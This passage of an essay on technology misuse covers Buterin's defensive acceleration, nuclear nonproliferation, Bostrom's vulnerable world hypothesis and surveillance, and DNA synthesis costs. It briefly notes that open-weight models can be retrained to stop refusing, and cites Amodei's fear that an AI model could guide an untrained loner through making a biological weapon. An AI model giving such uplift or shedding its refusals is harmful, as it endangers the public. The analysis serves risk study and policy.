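Diamandis and Kotler discuss misuse in an appendix to *Abundance* on the dangers of exponential technologies. They start from Joy's essay and cover bioterrorism, cybercrime and robots that take people's jobs, but they doubt that bans could stop the technologies. Kurzweil covers the subject in "Peril", one of the eight chapters of *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He is cautiously optimistic there, much as he was in his reply to Joy.

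Andreessen's manifesto runs to 5,200 words in 15 parts, as the journalist Rachyl Jones (2023) reported, but none of them deals with someone who uses a cheap technology to kill. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society. He writes that anyone with "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop" can contribute to technology, but doesn't consider how someone could use the same laptop to do harm. He comes closest to an answer when he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. One of his examples is vaccines, but in the Covid-19 pandemic they arrived too late to save millions of people.

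Andreessen had taken misuse more seriously four months earlier, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He conceded that criminals and terrorists would use AI, but thought it was hopeless to restrict the technology because AI, unlike plutonium, consists of mathematics and code that anyone can get. He proposed relying on existing laws against the crimes and using AI for defence. Joy had started from much the same premise and concluded that people should limit the knowledge.

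Altman discusses misuse in a few sentences of *Three Observations*. He accepts that safety and individual empowerment will require trade-offs, and leans towards empowerment because he fears that authoritarian governments would otherwise use AI for mass surveillance. He also hopes that anyone in 2035 will be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. Taken literally, that would include people who intend to do harm.

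In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) cheap and widely available. He defines an aligned system as one that reliably acts towards what people collectively want in the long term. Such a system would presumably refuse to help a murderer, so solving alignment would also prevent much misuse, but only if users couldn't alter the system. Someone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and Altman doesn't explain how superintelligence could be widely available without this happening. He trusts society to adapt quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of reassuring readers that all will be well when by default it won't be.

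By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was giving a more guarded reason for moving fast. He wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against the dangers of other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, set out a position centred on defence in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word response to Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks the pursuit of profit alone won't lead people to develop the right kinds. In a later essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives the full name of his position as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up the technologies that make protection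 easier than attack, without handing more power to a central authority.

He illustrates this with a new virus in the year 2042. Filters already clean the air in many buildings, pocket air testers get a software update to detect the virus, and hospitals expect instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. About 60 per cent of people follow simple advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months. To see why modest measures could be enough, suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If filters halve this to 1.5 and the precautions cut it by another 40 per cent, each patient infects only 0.9 others on average. A thousand cases then lead to 900, those to 810, and the disease dies out.

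Clean air limits the harm each release of a virus can do, so the authorities don't have to find the attacker, reduce the number of people who could make a virus, or guess which of them are murderous. It also helps against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. Buterin values solar panels and batteries for a similar reason, since people who generate and store their own power are less exposed when the grid fails.

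Buterin rejects speeding everything up because, where attack is easy, people face constant danger until someone takes charge as their protector and stays in power. He also rejects central control, since the centre may be the source of the danger. He argues that a general slowdown would reward whoever cheats, though he counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far.

Paying for defence is harder than Buterin's example suggests. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires the essay but points out that markets undersupply safety. A café owner who installs good air filters protects the whole neighbourhood from infection but isn't paid for that protection. Nielsen adds that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of their value. Defences against a disease that doesn't exist yet have few customers, so they may never be produced in the volumes that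 bring costs down. Solar panels had a similar problem, because their early buyers couldn't charge the rest of the world for cleaner air or cheaper panels later. Subsidies overcame this problem, and governments could also subsidise filters and vaccine factories.

Nielsen's main objection concerns "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is probably to avoid discovering them, and Buterin doesn't explain how to do that. Defensive research might even make matters worse, because most technologies have both good and bad uses. A laboratory that studies how a virus escapes immunity, in order to design a better vaccine, may learn how to make a more dangerous virus.

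Buterin was most struck by the objection that the world had too little time to build all these defences. Some critics expected superhuman AI within about six years, so they wanted governments to slow the dangerous work as well. In response, Buterin proposes legal liability for the harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country over another. But the scheme would still put a few institutions in charge of a bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with the decentralised world he wants.

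### Past gains and the worst case

The strongest evidence for the abundance account is how much life has improved. In 1800 more than 40 per cent of children died before the age of five, and now fewer than 4 per cent do. Pessimists predicted disaster many times over that period and were mostly wrong. But these gains are averages, and the average benefit of a technology does not limit the worst harm one person could do with it.

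Suppose a billion people each gain $1,000 a year from some technology, for a total of $1 trillion. Suppose too that each user has a one in 100 billion chance each year of causing $200 trillion of damage, nearly two years of the world's output. Such damage would happen about once a century and cost an average of $2 trillion a year, twice the technology's benefit. Yet in 99 years out of 100, people would see a gain of $1 trillion and no loss.

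Doubling the number of users would double both the gains and the expected damage, so wider use alone can't make the gains outweigh the damage. If civilisation couldn't recover from the damage, wider use would make the balance worse, because the disaster would probably come sooner and end all later gains.

Holding technology back does harm that is just as real, although its victims are harder to identify. The deaths of people whom AI could have saved count even if nobody intended them. Andreessen goes too far in calling them "a form of murder", since someone who delays a technology to prevent a catastrophe isn't trying to kill anyone. Public opposition helped to stop the construction of American nuclear power stations, for example, and many of them would have prevented deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and other fossil fuels. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen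 estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million such deaths.

These losses are a strong argument against slowing technology in general, but a weaker one against restricting a particular dangerous technology. Nielsen points out that people have given up asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and he counts this as progress. Delaying solar panels by ten years would have meant burning much more coal, and it would not have prevented any massacres. But delaying a cheap method of making a lethal virus might save millions of lives, even if it set back some medical research.

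## Nuclear weapons, and Bostrom's case of a cheap bomb

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft AI, comes close to treating the spread of technology as a law of history. He argues that people want a useful technology, that their spending funds better and cheaper versions, and that the cheaper versions reach still more people. Printing presses, cars and computer chips all followed this pattern. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who reviewed the book for a US military journal, note that he treats falling costs as at least as important to innovation as scientific breakthroughs.

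Suleyman calls the result "the containment problem". In a passage that his publisher reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), he argues that inventors quickly lose control over what other people do with their inventions. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railway building, and the makers of refrigerators didn't set out to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Losing that ability is a loss of control over access, but the containment problem is wider than the five-step argument because it includes harm that nobody intended. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Suleyman spends about three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, while regularly reminding readers that it must be.

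The rule is easiest to believe if one considers only successful inventions. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and never became cheap. If Suleyman replied that it wasn't useful enough, nobody could apply the rule until they knew what people would buy in large numbers.

Suleyman accepts nuclear weapons as a partial exception. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group ever has. He lists four features that make new technologies hard to contain: they have many uses, they improve very fast, they let a small actor do disproportionate damage, and they increasingly act on their own. Nuclear weapons have only the third, so they were always a likely exception.

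### Why so few states have the bomb

The bomb did get cheaper, at least for states that already had it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. By August 1945 it had produced three bombs with a combined yield of about 60 kilotonnes, so each kilotonne cost over $300 million. Nielsen also cites an estimate for a later American weapon, the B83, that comes to about $8,000 per kilotonne. That figure understates what the B83 really cost, because the government had already spent decades paying for reactors, factories and tests. This earlier spending also explains why the bomb didn't spread as its price fell. Almost all the savings went to the states that had spent the most, because any other state had to build a nuclear industry before it could make bombs cheaply.

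The industry supplies plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials that limit who can build a bomb. Knowledge of how to build one has spread much further than either material. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government had gone to court to stop it, and nobody has traced a new nuclear-armed state to the article. Ted Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons for the United States, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. Nuclear weapons have stayed rare largely because they require these materials, unlike the weapons Joy feared, which need only knowledge.

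Inspectors can also keep track of a material more easily when it is scarce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material from power stations and laboratories. Almost every state has signed, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea signed and then left. In May 2026 the members failed to agree on a review of the treaty, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. The treaty is still in force, though Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that experts think it has lost legitimacy.

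Deterrence is better at explaining why nuclear states haven't used their bombs than why other states have none. A government that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first, but deterrence also gives a threatened government a reason to want its own bomb. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned that influential people, including some world leaders, were promoting nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. Deterrence has limited the spread of the bomb mainly through alliances. The United States protects Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they have less need of their own weapons. Deterrence would do much less to restrain a terrorist group with no territory to defend.

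Many governments also decided that they didn't want the bomb. In 1963, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021), President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. A Defense Department memo of the same year predicted only eight more. It listed cost as one possible restraint, along with the lack of a military need, legal restrictions, foreign reactions, moral pressure and the hope that nuclear weapons wouldn't spread. Even the memo's forecast was too high, since the number of nuclear states has risen only from four in 1963 to nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

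### Kemp on the centrifuge

If cost had been the main obstacle, the number of nuclear states should have risen as the technology got easier. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, argues that it did get much easier. He studied the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium for power stations and can also enrich it for bombs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could stop.

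In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran. The engineering tools needed to make centrifuges were the best in the world in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of the countries with the technology, including Italy and Sweden, did not build a bomb. Kemp thinks these governments were content to know that they could make one if they had to. Without a serious threat, they valued good economic and political relations with the rest of the world more than a weapon.

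In the nuclear case, the pessimistic argument therefore fails between its first and second steps, because many states became able to produce bomb material but few went on to acquire the bomb. If Kemp is right, the falling cost of a weapon is a poor guide to how many governments will have it, and diplomats should focus less on blocking the sale of parts and more on the threats and ambitions that make governments want a bomb.

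Kemp's evidence doesn't show that controls on technology are useless, though. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that struggled because they couldn't run a research programme, and he grants that technical barriers make such failures more likely. Controls also affect a government's choice, because it is readier to go without the bomb if inspectors can assure it that its neighbours have none. Some governments had little choice. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, observes that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and doubts that Kemp's article will settle the argument.

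The success is also less secure than a count of nine states suggests. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier, but it expects the long decline to reverse. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* gives SIPRI's estimate that North Korea went from 50 warheads to 60 in a year. Within each state, many people may be able to start a nuclear attack. Bostrom cites a claim that for part of the Cold War American presidents delegated launch authority several ranks down the chain of command. During the coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. A nuclear weapon could also explode by accident. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and according to a government engineer's later account, a single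 switch kept one of them from exploding.

The restraint of governments gives little reason to expect the same from individuals. A government has cities and trade to lose, and others know where to strike back. There are also fewer than 200 governments, so diplomats can negotiate with each one, which would be impossible with millions of individuals. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. The difficulty of the work stopped them, since even a centrifuge programme that nearly any state could manage takes a workforce, a site and years of effort.

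### A bomb made of glass and metal

Bostrom asks what would have happened if no bottleneck had made nuclear weapons hard to build. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's alternative history, which he calls "easy nukes", Szilard also realises that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This is physically impossible, but nobody could have known that in 1933.

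Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to stumble on it. Only a warning about the danger would give them a reason to stop publishing, but it would also let more people know. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to close every physics department. The expelled students would wonder what the government was hiding, and some would work it out. One of them might tell a friend to show off, or publish the secret in protest at the ban. Secrecy has the same weakness as defence against many attackers, because one person's decision is enough to defeat it. If a thousand people knew and each had a one in 500 chance of talking, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be about 14 per cent.

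The other possibility is to remove the ingredients. A government might confiscate batteries and windowpanes after a few cities had been destroyed, but it could never find every piece of glass. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and submit to constant searches, and anyone who keeps forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Survivors would remember how to make one, so the danger would return once they could produce glass again.

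Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, and he thinks this was luck, because nobody chose to make bomb material scarce.

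How much we can learn from Bostrom's impossible bomb depends on whether similar surprises could exist in the real world. Nielsen cites William Leahy, an American admiral and explosives expert who said in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake was understandable, because before people understood nuclear physics, it seemed absurd that bringing two pieces of metal together quickly could destroy a city.

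Some people object that if a disaster were really that easy to cause, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas a scientist who understands the theory can search for the dangerous ones. The objection has some force for dangers that could easily arise in nature, but a bomb or an engineered germ needn't be one of those.

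### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's formal claim is that if technological development continues, it will at some point bring within reach a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

Bostrom's *semi-anarchic default condition* consists of the three features of the present world that the five-step argument also relied on: "limited capacity for preventive policing", "limited capacity for global governance" and "diverse motivations". "Semi-anarchic" refers to anarchy at two levels. No authority above states can make them cooperate. Within states, even well-run ones, the police cannot prevent every murder, which a society can survive as long as each murderer kills only a few people.

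The condition makes the hypothesis less gloomy than its name. Bostrom claims only that some technology would doom civilisation if policing and world politics stayed roughly as they are. The threshold for devastation is also very high. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, and Bostrom calculates that this share is more than double the share who died in both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

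Easy nukes are Bostrom's model for a Type-1 vulnerability, which arises when destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. His other types don't depend on falling costs in the same way. In one, powerful states have strong incentives to strike first, a situation the Cold War came uncomfortably close to. In another, many people each do slight damage, as with greenhouse gases. In a third, inventors destroy civilisation by accident. A world in which bombs stayed expensive could still be vulnerable in all three ways.

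A simple formula expresses Bostrom's trade-off between how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If *D* is the number of deaths that counts as devastation and each successful attack kills *H* people, the number of successes it takes is

*k* = *D* / *H*.

With *D* at 1.2 billion, reaching it would take 1,200 successful attacks with a bomb that kills a million people, or one with a pathogen that kills 1.2 billion. The 1,200 bombers wouldn't need to know one another, so the police would have no conspiracy to infiltrate.

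Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue that making people slightly kinder would help very little. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon, and nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number might be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 10,000, all equally likely. Halving the 10,000 would prevent the disaster only if the number needed were above 5,000. On a scale where each factor of ten counts equally, the probability of that is

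log<sub>10</sub>(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5 per cent.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. This estimate depends on that even spread of uncertainty. For a weapon that people already understood well, halving the number of potential attackers could reduce the risk by far more, or not at all.

### How many people is too many

Suppose *N* people have a capability and each has a probability *p* of using it to attack in any given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't attack is 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one attack is

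1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With *p* at one in a million, the results are as follows.

| People with the capability | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | more than 99.99% |

As long as the chance of an attack is small, it rises in proportion to *N*, so ten times as many capable people make an attack ten times as likely. A fall in price could therefore turn a negligible danger into a near certainty, even if no one becomes more malicious. The chance also grows with time, so a hundred thousand capable people over ten years are as dangerous as a million in one year.

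The figure of one in a million is again invented, though it is similar to one of Bostrom's. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is both willing to commit mass destruction and impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people today. But his figure is the share of people who would do it if they could, whereas *p* is the chance that a given person does it within a year. If one person in a million were willing and each waited ten years on average for an opportunity, the yearly probability would be closer to one in ten million. Bostrom cites malicious hackers as evidence that people do harm for money, for ideology or out of curiosity, though he expects that far fewer of them would set off a nuclear bomb.

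The formula assumes that people decide independently of one another. Real attackers influence one another, which can make the formula too alarming or too reassuring. Suppose the million people belong to a thousand sects of a thousand members each, and that either all the members of a sect attack or none do. With the same *p*, the chance of any attack in a year falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but when a sect does attack, there are a thousand attacks. The expected number is one a year in both cases. The sects are therefore less of a worry than independent attackers if society cannot survive even one attack, and more of a worry if it can survive ten but not a thousand.

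The first attack may inspire imitators. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack, everyone would think of it as something a person could do. The formula would then underestimate the number of later attacks. But a first attack can also frighten governments into a crackdown that prevents more. Airlines and governments tightened security, for example, after the hijackings of September 2001.

The assumption of a constant *p* is just as doubtful. If the first hundred people to get a capability are vetted government scientists and the next million are members of the public, *p* probably rises with *N*, and the danger grows faster than the table shows. If the most determined people get it first and those who get it later want it for ordinary purposes, the danger grows more slowly. Skill and motive may also be linked, which is a central issue for biological weapons. And *p* may vary from year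 to year. If *p* were two in a million in half the years and zero in the others, the average would still be one in a million, but a million people would produce at least one attack in only about 43 per cent of years.

Nuclear states have together possessed nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years since 1945, counting each state's years separately, and none has made a nuclear attack since Nagasaki. If the yearly probability of an attack had been 0.6 per cent for each state, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of such a long run without one, so a much higher probability is hard to believe. But even at 0.6 per cent each, nine states would have a combined risk of about 5 per cent a year. The record is therefore compatible with a high risk of attack by nuclear states, and it provides almost no evidence about *p* for a stranger with a cheap weapon.

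### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects halting all technological progress as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous work and speeding up protective work. For example, he would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power couldn't make up for more states getting the bomb. Changing people's motives would make the world safe only if it worked on almost everyone. The other two ways are extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance.

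By the formula, if a million people could attack and *p* were one in a million, the police would have to stop 99 per cent of attackers to bring the yearly chance of a successful attack down to about 1 per cent. If a hundred million people could attack, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent to reach the same level. The threat of punishment won't deter all of these people, so the police would have to catch the rest before they acted.

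To show what this might take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and software passes any suspicious activity to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output, and it might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. Falling costs might put a terrible weapon into everyone's hands, but the prices of cameras, data storage and computing are falling too, which might make it affordable to watch everyone.

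Making cameras cheaper doesn't make judgements about their footage reliable. Suppose that 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion are plotting mass murder, and that software correctly flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 7,900 plotters and 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, but imprisoning everyone this software flagged would mean ten times as many. Questioning them instead would do far less damage, but the police would then need to tell a plotter's lies from an honest explanation.

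Policing inside states isn't enough if one country refuses to take part. A single pathogen released in a country whose constitution protects privacy could kill a billion people. Bostrom therefore wants a global authority that can compel states to act, at least over the worst dangers. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could play that role.

Nuclear diplomacy gives some idea of how hard this would be. By an estimate Bostrom cites, the United States alone spent $9.3 trillion in 2018 dollars on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Both superpowers knew they might destroy each other, and they still managed only limited disarmament. But governments did stop most of the expected spread of the bomb without a world government. They could because they had fissile material to monitor and only a few dozen governments to persuade. Bostrom's remedy is for a technology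 where neither condition holds.

Suleyman puts his hopes in stronger nation-states. Khooshabeh and Underwood agree with him about the containment problem but argue that no single state can solve it, because almost anyone could eventually use an American or Chinese advance. They think states will have to give up some sovereignty in order to cooperate. They are right that one state can't do it alone, but they don't explain what would make rivals surrender sovereignty, a problem Bostrom also leaves unsolved.

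Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny. Surveillance on this scale could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. If the wrong people captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that a better system was possible or to give refuge to those who fled.

A panopticon could endanger people's lives as well as their liberty. In the twentieth century some governments killed millions of their own people through executions, camps and man-made famines. In a note, Bostrom imagines that a ruler with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of the population without fearing a revolt or an economic collapse. A panopticon would reduce the number of people who could devastate civilisation, but its operators might be free to kill on the same scale as the handful of murderers it was built to guard against, and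 nobody would be in a position to stop them.

Bostrom argues for acting early because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a discovery could become dangerous within days. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill. He suggests that governments could build the system beforehand and leave most of it switched off. Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance and civil liberties, had already explained the problem with this in 2013, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. The authorities might spend many years using cameras in every home only with a warrant, but the cameras would still be there when people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence came to power.

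The paper gives two possible answers. First, designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and could release only the information needed for a particular decision. Second, a cautious project in calm times might forestall a reckless one in a crisis. The first would help against a single corrupt official, but much less against a government that appoints all the bodies. The second assumes that the cautious builders will still be in charge when the crisis comes.

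The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on a draft in 2018, said Bostrom had spent years pointing out future problems that more governance could help with. Someone who searched equally hard for disasters caused by powerful governments would find many, some of them real. Bostrom's paper says almost nothing about these disasters, though he warns readers that he left out the arguments about them because they are well known, not because they are weak.

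Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but thinks the panopticon would make sense only if a catastrophic technology were very likely and about to arrive. Even then, he suspects there are alternatives. He also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that suppresses catastrophic risks, with strong enough guarantees to protect freedom and privacy. He finds it encouraging that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency have done less harm to individuals than he would have predicted, given how much they know. He sees plenty of room for improvement, since most surveillance has operated with little outside oversight.

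The comparison with Apple is limited because Apple can know a great deal about its customers without having to prevent anything they do, and it has no prisons. An organisation that must stop every mass murderer needs the power to break down doors on weak evidence, and people with that power do most of the harm in a police state. Nielsen admits that he hasn't worked out how to build a better system, and that "provable" can't have its full mathematical meaning in the real world.

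For existing technologies, the nuclear record supports much narrower surveillance than a panopticon. Monitoring a scarce material costs less than monitoring every person, intrudes on fewer people and would be less useful to a tyrant. Bostrom also recommends starting with limited measures, such as closer monitoring of dangerous laboratories. He regards them as partial protection because they would fail if the next black ball needed only common materials. A defence that made attacks survivable would be another solution, but he thinks none exists for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones.

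Bostrom doesn't estimate the odds that the urn contains a black ball. He also leaves open whether surveillance and global governance would be worth having on balance, and how likely it is that such a system could be kept from abuse. Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent, and how dangerous each one is depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade than in one made of wood and thatch.

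## DNA synthesis and biological weapons

Inspectors can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by tracking uranium and plutonium, but biological weapons have no equivalent material to track. Microbes live everywhere and copy themselves, scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous ones, and companies make DNA to order. If cheap technology alone could enable anyone to commit mass killing, one would expect to see it first in biology.

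### The price of reading and writing DNA

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, and their order carries the genetic information. *Sequencing* means reading that order, and *synthesis* means building new DNA to match a sequence stored on a computer. Sequencing has become cheaper much faster than synthesis, although people often talk about the falling price of DNA as a single trend.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of reading DNA from 2001 to 2022, in a series republished in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025). Reading a billion bases cost about $5.3 million in September 2001 and about $6 in May 2022. On average, the cost halved about once a year, but it plunged after 2007, when laboratories switched to a new kind of machine, and stalled in the early 2010s. Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst who has charted DNA prices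 since the early 2000s, wrote on synthesis.cc (2014) that the leading manufacturer, Illumina, had no reason to cut prices until a serious competitor appeared. By 2025, one of its competitors, Ultima Genomics, was advertising the sequencing of a human genome for $80.

Writing DNA also became much cheaper at first. Around 2000, companies charged $10 or more per base for a synthetic gene, and by the late 2010s some charged less than 10 cents. The price has hardly moved since. In January 2026 the manufacturer Elegen cut its price to 7 cents per base pair. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026) describes that as the going rate for lower-quality DNA, and Twist Bioscience was selling gene fragments for about that much several years earlier. Elegen claims far fewer errors, so customers may be getting better DNA for the same money.

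Short strands are cheaper than whole genes, but their price is harder to establish. The average was about $0.05 a base in 2014, according to synthesis.cc's *On DNA and Transistors*. For strands made in tiny volumes by newer methods, Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) gives a range from $0.00001 to $0.001 and cautions that the data are difficult to pin down. Even the firmer prices can mislead, because companies have often sold DNA for less than it cost them to make (Carlson, synthesis.cc, 2022). Some of the past decline may therefore reflect investors' losses rather than better technology.

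Carlson also explains why DNA synthesis may never get cheaper as fast as computer chips. A company that wants yeast to produce a drug may order many versions of a gene while it looks for the best one. Once that gene is inside the yeast, the cells copy it every time they divide, so the company doesn't need to buy it again. But every additional phone needs another chip, so under Wright's rule chips should get cheaper faster.

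Self-copying also makes the price of DNA less important because, as Joy saw, an attacker pays only for the first copy. At seven cents a base, 10,000 bases cost $700. Halving the price again would save $350, which is unlikely to change an attacker's plans and matters much less than the other costs.

In 2018, a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta reported that it had reconstructed the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a company, at a reported cost of about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, which a worldwide vaccination campaign had eradicated. Critics said the paper brought the return of smallpox closer for little benefit, since doctors already had vaccines. Evans answered that experts had long known such work was possible, and that his team was looking for a safer vaccine. Two leading journals rejected the paper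 before *PLOS ONE* published it.

Many private groups could raise $100,000, but that figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. It was the cost of one more project at a laboratory with decades of experience with related viruses, and it didn't include training the scientists or building the laboratory.

### Skill and the wish to kill

Few people have had both the ability and the desire to make a biological weapon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on his own site in January 2026, Amodei thinks this has protected the world and that AI may end this protection. He reasons that someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline.

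Amodei accepts that there are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Such cases are rare, and Amodei notes that none of the attackers he discusses used a contagious agent. He fears that an AI model could guide a loner with no special training through weeks or months of work and help whenever something went wrong, giving them a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons for restraint.

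If he is right, calculations that give every capable person the same yearly probability of attacking, *p*, understate what happens when skill stops mattering. Suppose there are *N*<sub>1</sub> experts, each with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, and *N*<sub>2</sub> other people, each with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. While only the experts are able to attack, the expected number of attacks a year is *N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>. Once everyone is able, it becomes

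*N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *N*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 experts are able to carry out a biological attack and each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year. They would produce about one attack every 10,000 years. If AI gave the same ability to 10 million more people, each with a one in a million chance a year, there would be about ten attacks a year. The number of capable people would grow about a thousandfold, but the expected number of attacks would grow about a hundred-thousandfold because each newcomer is a hundred times as likely to attack as each expert.

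The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that such people may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It may also take months of patience. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He answers that most people don't want to commit it and are busy.

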